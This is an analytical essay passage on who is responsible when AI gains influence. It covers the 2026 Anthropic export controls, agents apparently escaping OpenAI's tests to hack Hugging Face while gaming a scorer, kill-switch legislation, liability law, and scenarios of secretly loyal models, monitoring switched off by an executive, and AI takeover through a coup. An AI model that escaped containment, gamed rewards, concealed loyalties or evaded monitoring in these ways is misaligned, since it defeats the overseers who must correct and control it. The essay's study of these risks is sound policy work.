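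### Why the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government's actual conduct in 2026 looks quite different at first. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with additional safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how quickly officials turned against the release. On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that it had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order that evening, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

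The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Officials and their critics have given several explanations, which point to three different concerns.

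The formal reason for the export controls was foreign access. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the order. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls.

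Officials feared that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique for getting past the safeguards had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

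Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied this and said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem.

The government's main concern seems to have been foreign access to such a capable model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that officials had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This makes a vendetta against Anthropic a less likely explanation. Bad relations may still have made the government harsher toward Anthropic, which received an order threatening criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request before its release.

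None of the stated reasons was that Mythos or Fable might have its own aims. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but the agreement that ended the dispute mostly concerned misuse. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. It also blocked the technique that had alarmed officials. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

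The episode is good evidence that a government will not always protect a leading AI company. Officials acted within about a day, at considerable cost to a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon had contacted them, so the developer was not their only source of information. Users then pressed for the models' return, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which shows the kind of reliance that makes a pause disruptive.

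This episode is weaker evidence that a government would shut down a disloyal AI. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, so it had little prestige to lose. The order was aimed at foreigners, and American employees and customers could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to separate them from foreign users. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Competition with China keeps Agent-4 running in *AI 2027*, but in this case it was a reason to restrict a model. Still, a government can treat an AI as a national asset by keeping it from foreigners and using it at home, and an AI that was gaining influence over its American users could have continued to do so.

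### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted each company to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Unpublished discoveries at the two companies had raised fears that AI could soon endanger the encryption protecting the internet.

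*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the effort to a secret regulatory regime. By December 8, however, the NSA was disputing such accounts, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so it is uncertain exactly what the agency requested.

If the reports are right, the NSA was willing to slow two leading companies despite competition from China. It worried about what the research might reveal, and its remedy would have brought the work closer to the state. This could make a disloyal AI easier or harder to discover. NSA staff would see some of the work themselves instead of having to rely on the companies' accounts. But secrecy would mean fewer people could notice something wrong, and an agency that gained a code-breaking system might be reluctant to give it up.

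### Washington after the Hugging Face intrusion

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, AI agents did something their developer did not intend. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", so at least some legislators were thinking about the AI as well as the company.

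According to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. These companies would have to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

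Companies would also have to report certain incidents, including any in which a model sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitoring. Incidents that occur during structured testing would be exempt, and that exemption could cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion helped promote the bill but did not inspire it, since the draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed it.

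A government cannot stop an AI if the developer has no means of doing so. A kill switch would remove that obstacle, but it would not make the government more willing to act. The secretary who had to give the order would belong to an administration whose agencies depended on the system and whose president wanted to beat China.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, raises a similar problem with the FRONTIER Act, another bill that members of both parties introduced that summer. The bill includes emergency shutdown powers but gives enforcement to an official the Commerce Secretary would appoint. If that official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, including the states. Mowshowitz supports the simpler Kill Switch Act, but points out that a large company could easily afford $20 million a day. That is about $7.3 billion a year, which might be less than the company would lose by withdrawing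 its best model.

The administration seems to have responded more mildly to models breaking into another company than to Fable, which had led to an emergency order because foreigners might misuse it. It sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework, already in development, for testing new models. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington soon afterwards, reporters asked whether the intrusion had come up in his meetings. "Not really", he replied. One reason for the milder response may be that there was less left to stop, since Altman said OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model.

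Klonick thinks Congress was focused on the wrong danger. OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and failed to contain its tests, so Klonick sees an ordinary company that cut corners, and argues that talk of unstoppable machines flatters the company and leads to poor laws. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, and liability for harm to others. A government could adopt these measures without believing that an AI has aims of its own. They would still help it find out whether one does, because officials would no longer have to take the developer's word for what the AI was doing.

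## The case that the company or state is the right target

Klonick's complaint about talk of unstoppable machines is one version of the common view that the people who run an AI system are the ones to worry about. If they are, the foreign government is right to treat the trading company as the threat, and searching for a separate power inside the company would waste time or let someone avoid responsibility. Not all of the four main arguments for this view deny that an AI could have influence of its own, and the legal argument would hold even if it did.

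### Obedient AI and ambitious people

An AI that does whatever its deployer wants has no influence of its own, but it could make the deployer extremely powerful. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, so anyone planning a coup has to win some of them over. A leader who could replace them with AI systems might not need their support.

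This could happen openly. A government rushing to match a foreign rival might buy robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots could then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of an AI company's researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors. These might eventually include military systems that pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the armed forces deploy them. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending against such tampering, distinguishes it from sabotage that makes a model perform worse. Developers can catch that kind of sabotage fairly easily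 by monitoring performance, but a secretly loyal model could do excellent work for everyone until the person it served needed it to do something else.

The third route Forethought describes is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into the military's existing robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

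AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* follows the secret version step by step. The head of OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, fears that the government is about to push him aside. Using a hunt for spies as a pretext, he persuades a few employees to give him the access he needs to switch off monitoring. Copies of an unrestricted AI then make the company's next model loyal to him. The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but he no longer needs it. Rival companies' AIs audit the model and find nothing. The executive ends up with real authority over a President whose own authority is only formal, like a shogun under a Japanese emperor.

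The team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, on the condition that no AI takeover happens. The condition matters if we want to compare the two dangers. Let t be the probability of an AI takeover and c the team's guess. The overall probability of a dictator of this kind is then (1 − t)c, which is larger than t only if:

t < c/(1 + c)

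The probability of an AI takeover would have to be below about 17% if c is 20%, and below about 2% if c is 2%. Someone who put an AI takeover at 30% could put the executive's dictatorship at 14% at most. The total for human power grabs would be higher, because the guesses leave out small groups and heads of state. These guesses are a good reason to take human power grabs seriously, but they don't establish that obedient AI is the likelier danger.

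The scenario also assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, even though nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension. But it thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to those insiders, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. That may be a better reason than the probabilities to focus on the people.

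Another reason would be that people would do more harm with the power than an AI would. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. Anyone willing to seize the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and might be sadistic or vengeful. An AI that took over would not have learned to accept human control, but it might still have learned to care about human welfare. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

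Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. We know roughly how much human values vary but far less about the values of future AI systems, so the AIs that seize power might be much worse than the typical one. A secure human ruler would have less to gain from mistreating people. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tests that reward them for completing tasks, with only a small share devoted to kindness or honesty. Davidson thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future but would probably still create a lot that humans value.

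The incidents of 2026 make the point about training more worrying. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to trick an automated scorer, and automated rewards might well encourage that habit. They showed no sign of cruelty, but they were far from the honest, patient models Davidson had in mind. In any case, the comparison is between outcomes, so even if a human dictator would be worse, that wouldn't help the foreign government work out whether the trading company had produced one.

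### AI that can only act through institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They class it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining technologies that people used.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since refined the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They reject the idea, which they find among both AI executives and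 some of the industry's strongest critics, that a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and have started testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. Running a company is largely open-ended work, so this is some evidence against an AI steering one by itself today. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

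Their argument is strong against the scenario in which an AI escapes onto the internet and rules the world from there. It is weaker against one in which an AI works through a deployer, because that AI would have the institution's staff, licences and bank accounts. If AI can act only through institutions, its influence will look like theirs, which is how people come to mistake one for the other. Slow institutions would give people more time to notice the mistake, but they may also be slow to withdraw a system once they depend on it.

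Kapoor and colleagues favour many defences against AI risks besides alignment, and call society's resilience the most neglected. A country can build resilience without first settling who is in control. One with large stocks of the metal its arms industry uses can cope with the trading company's purchases whether a manager or an AI ordered them.

Other critics think that the way people talk about AI serves the companies selling it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since John McCarthy needed a label to hold together a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. Scientists who speak of thinking machines also benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*,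 criticize the technology, the firms that sell it, and the governments those firms increasingly control, but not the ethics of individual users.

In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, calls the fear of a malevolent machine the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Butterick objects that such stories frighten people without pointing to realistic policies, but accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containment and considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malicious AI.

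These critics are right that a company can benefit from describing its product as a being with a will of its own. The description makes the product sound impressive and, as Joo's experiments suggest, may also reduce blame on the company. But an AI can have independent influence without malice or a mind. People who distrust the trading company have their own reason to find out whether its AI has such influence, because a promise they extract from its executives is useless if the executives can't keep it.

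### Making the deployer answer for its AI

A court can make a company pay for harm without deciding whether the company's AI has power. After the break-ins of July 2026, American lawyers began to argue about how far existing law allows this.

Criminal law was a poor fit. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer "knowingly" or "intentionally" without permission. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thought it a stretch to say that the companies had intended the break-ins and said that any intention on the agent's part would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes.

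In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Voss (2026) considers the possible defendants and concludes that "there is nobody to charge". The model is not a legal person. Nobody at OpenAI told it to go near Hugging Face or knew that it had. A company is normally liable for what its employees do on the job, but a model is not an employee. Voss, a software developer and not a lawyer, finds this absurd, because if you told a bot to make as much money as possible and it robbed a bank, surely somebody would have committed a crime.

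The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be reckless under the statute if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. They cite a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But the provision they rely on covers someone who intentionally gets into a computer and then recklessly causes damage. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI apparently did not intend its model to do so. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI carries out the intrusion.

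The blogger mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, goes further and argues that the companies did intend the break-ins, because these followed foreseeably from their design choices. There is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen such break-ins. Voss points to a May 2026 paper on ExploitGym, co-written by OpenAI researchers. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's targets, 90 of them through flaws other than the assigned ones. OpenAI's normal filters, once restored, stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs and blocked every attempted exploit. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards.

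Foreseeing a risk is still different from intending the result. The law professor Ryan Calo, in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a prosecution would succeed, since the company would have to be at least substantially certain that the crime would occur. Calo and others see better prospects for civil cases, where the burden of proof is lower. The attorney Ahmed Ghappour states the principle in ZURB's *Your Agent Hacked a Company. Now Who Pays?*: "The model is the company's tool." A company that deploys a model capable of breaking into systems remains responsible for where it goes.

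Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation and about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did so on September 29. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants legal mechanisms that connect harm by an AI agent to a responsible person or company. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes how the complaint uses AB 316 to counter in advance the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.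 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Lawmakers could go further than AB 316. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a central dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The first rule, strict liability, already applies to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whatever an AI does as the deploying company's own act. Where the law requires intent, the company would be liable if a court found that the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did.

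There are good reasons to hold the deployer answerable. It chose to run the system, profits from it, and has assets to compensate people. But a verdict against a company doesn't settle who was in control, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) covered the suit's announcement on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the Hugging Face attack an entirely foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims are consistent because a company can be responsible for losing control, and much of the state's case is that OpenAI should have had control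 and didn't.

Suppose a court orders the trading company to pay damages for cornering the metal market. The managers now have a strong reason to correct the AI if they can. If they can't, the company pays, the purchases continue, and the managers may ask the AI how to reduce their legal exposure. The court would learn little from the damages alone about whether the managers could correct the AI.

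An injunction would provide more information. If a judge orders the company to stop buying the metal and checks a month later, that is close to a reversal test, and the company can't refuse to take part as it could with an outside researcher. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over records, though this may take a long time. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

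### Processes that nobody runs

The arguments so far assume that somebody in particular is in charge. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a harmful process can persist no matter which agents fill its roles. Such a process is "robust" because others make up for anyone who drops out, which makes it hard to stop. It is "agent-agnostic" because we can explain it without saying much about who takes part.

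Critch's main example is a "production web". Companies adopt AI tools that help managers, then let the tools replace managers, because companies that do so outperform the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. Their output grows, but less of it benefits people, and eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. Critch tells one version in which management is automated first and another in which engineering is, and both end the same way without any AI having to plan the result.

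Imagine ten metals trading companies that can each cut costs by 8% by letting an AI buy without human approval. If a regulator makes only one of them bring back human approval, the main effect will be to move its customers to the other nine. Replacing that company's chief executive or its AI would achieve little, because the replacement would face the same competitors. A rule that covered all ten would remove the disadvantage. Critch's argument therefore supports acting on companies and governments because rules can be applied to them, but it doesn't support the belief that any one company holds the power. The foreign government would be wrong to think that breaking up the trading company would end the problem.

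One reply is that people would see the harm coming and agree on a rule. If each company's AI were obedient, it could warn the owners that the industry was heading for disaster and help them negotiate with other companies. People have sometimes solved such problems without AI, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they have often failed even with good information. And if the AIs leave out the warning, the loyalty of particular AI systems matters after all.

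A process can also look agent-agnostic when it isn't. If all ten traders run copies of one misaligned model, the model might explain their similar behaviour better than competition does. An investigator could ask some of the traders to switch to an unrelated model for a few months. Competition would be the better explanation if those traders kept behaving like the others, but if only they changed course, the investigator should look more closely at the model.

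### A leader who relies on a disloyal AI

The distinction between human and AI power no longer holds when a person seizes power through an AI that is not loyal to them. According to Forethought's report, such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power themselves. The coup would be less likely if the AI were obviously misaligned, because few plotters would trust it.

Suppose a defence minister uses AI-controlled drones to take over a country, believing the AI is loyal. The AI has its own aims, which for now are easier to pursue with the minister in office. At first each depends on the other, since the drones need fuel and spare parts from people who obey the minister, and the minister would be in prison without the drones. Over the next few years, AI-run factories and depots replace those people. Nobody sees a change because the AI still carries out the minister's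 orders, but the minister could no longer enforce an order that the AI rejected.

The AI Futures Project writes that a takeover with a loyal AI and one in which the AI later turns on its user "look basically identical from the outside". They may also look identical to the user, who can't inspect the AI's goals. The group hopes this will deter people from attempting a takeover, though the cautious people it might deter probably wouldn't attempt one anyway.

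The minister's opponents would be right to blame the minister, who chose to overthrow the government. Whether removing the minister would be enough depends on the AI.

| What the minister's AI is like | If opponents remove only the minister | If opponents replace only the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys whoever holds the office | The coup ends, but the next minister has the same tool | The minister can look for another obedient AI |
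| It is secretly loyal to the minister | It may keep working for the minister, or try to restore the minister to office | The minister can try to build another |
| It is disloyal | It stays in place and serves under a new minister | Its influence ends, but the minister remains in power |

Treating a human power grab as an AI takeover gives the culprit an excuse. The minister could say that the drones had malfunctioned, offer to shut them down, and stay in office to manage the emergency, and frightened people might be grateful. California's AB 316 rules out this excuse in civil cases, but a dictator's supporters could still accept it.

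The opposite error leaves the AI in place after the leader has gone. The new government would hold elections, put the minister on trial and perhaps keep the AI because it runs the army's supplies. The public would think the danger had passed, and officials would have less reason to examine the system. Keeping the AI can go wrong even when it has no aims of its own, because an AI loyal to a deposed leader also needs replacing, as the middle row of the table shows.

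Officials who can deal with only one threat at first have to weigh the errors against each other. Let d be the probability that the AI is disloyal, A the harm from leaving a disloyal AI in place, and H the harm from leaving the minister in place with a loyal one. If we set aside the danger that the minister poses even with a disloyal AI, it is better to start with the AI when:

dA > (1 − d)H, or equivalently d > H/(A + H)

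If the harms are equal, officials should start with the AI when they think it is more than 50% likely to be disloyal. That threshold falls to about 33% if leaving the AI would be twice as bad, and rises to about 67% if leaving the minister would be twice as bad. Davidson's argument would raise it. Forethought warns that AI systems could keep a coup's leaders in power indefinitely and go on pursuing those leaders' goals, so the fact that human rulers age and die may not lower the threshold.

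When the minister is ambitious and the AI is disloyal, targeting only one leaves the other free to act. The opponents would do better to arrest the minister and move the army to an unrelated system at the same time, if they can, because acting on one first would warn the other.

A deposed minister could be an unusually valuable witness, because only someone who gave the orders knows which ones the AI ignored. But the minister would also have a strong motive to claim that the AI had been in charge. A guilty minister and a deceived one would give much the same account, and investigators could tell them apart only with records that neither the minister nor the AI had been able to change.
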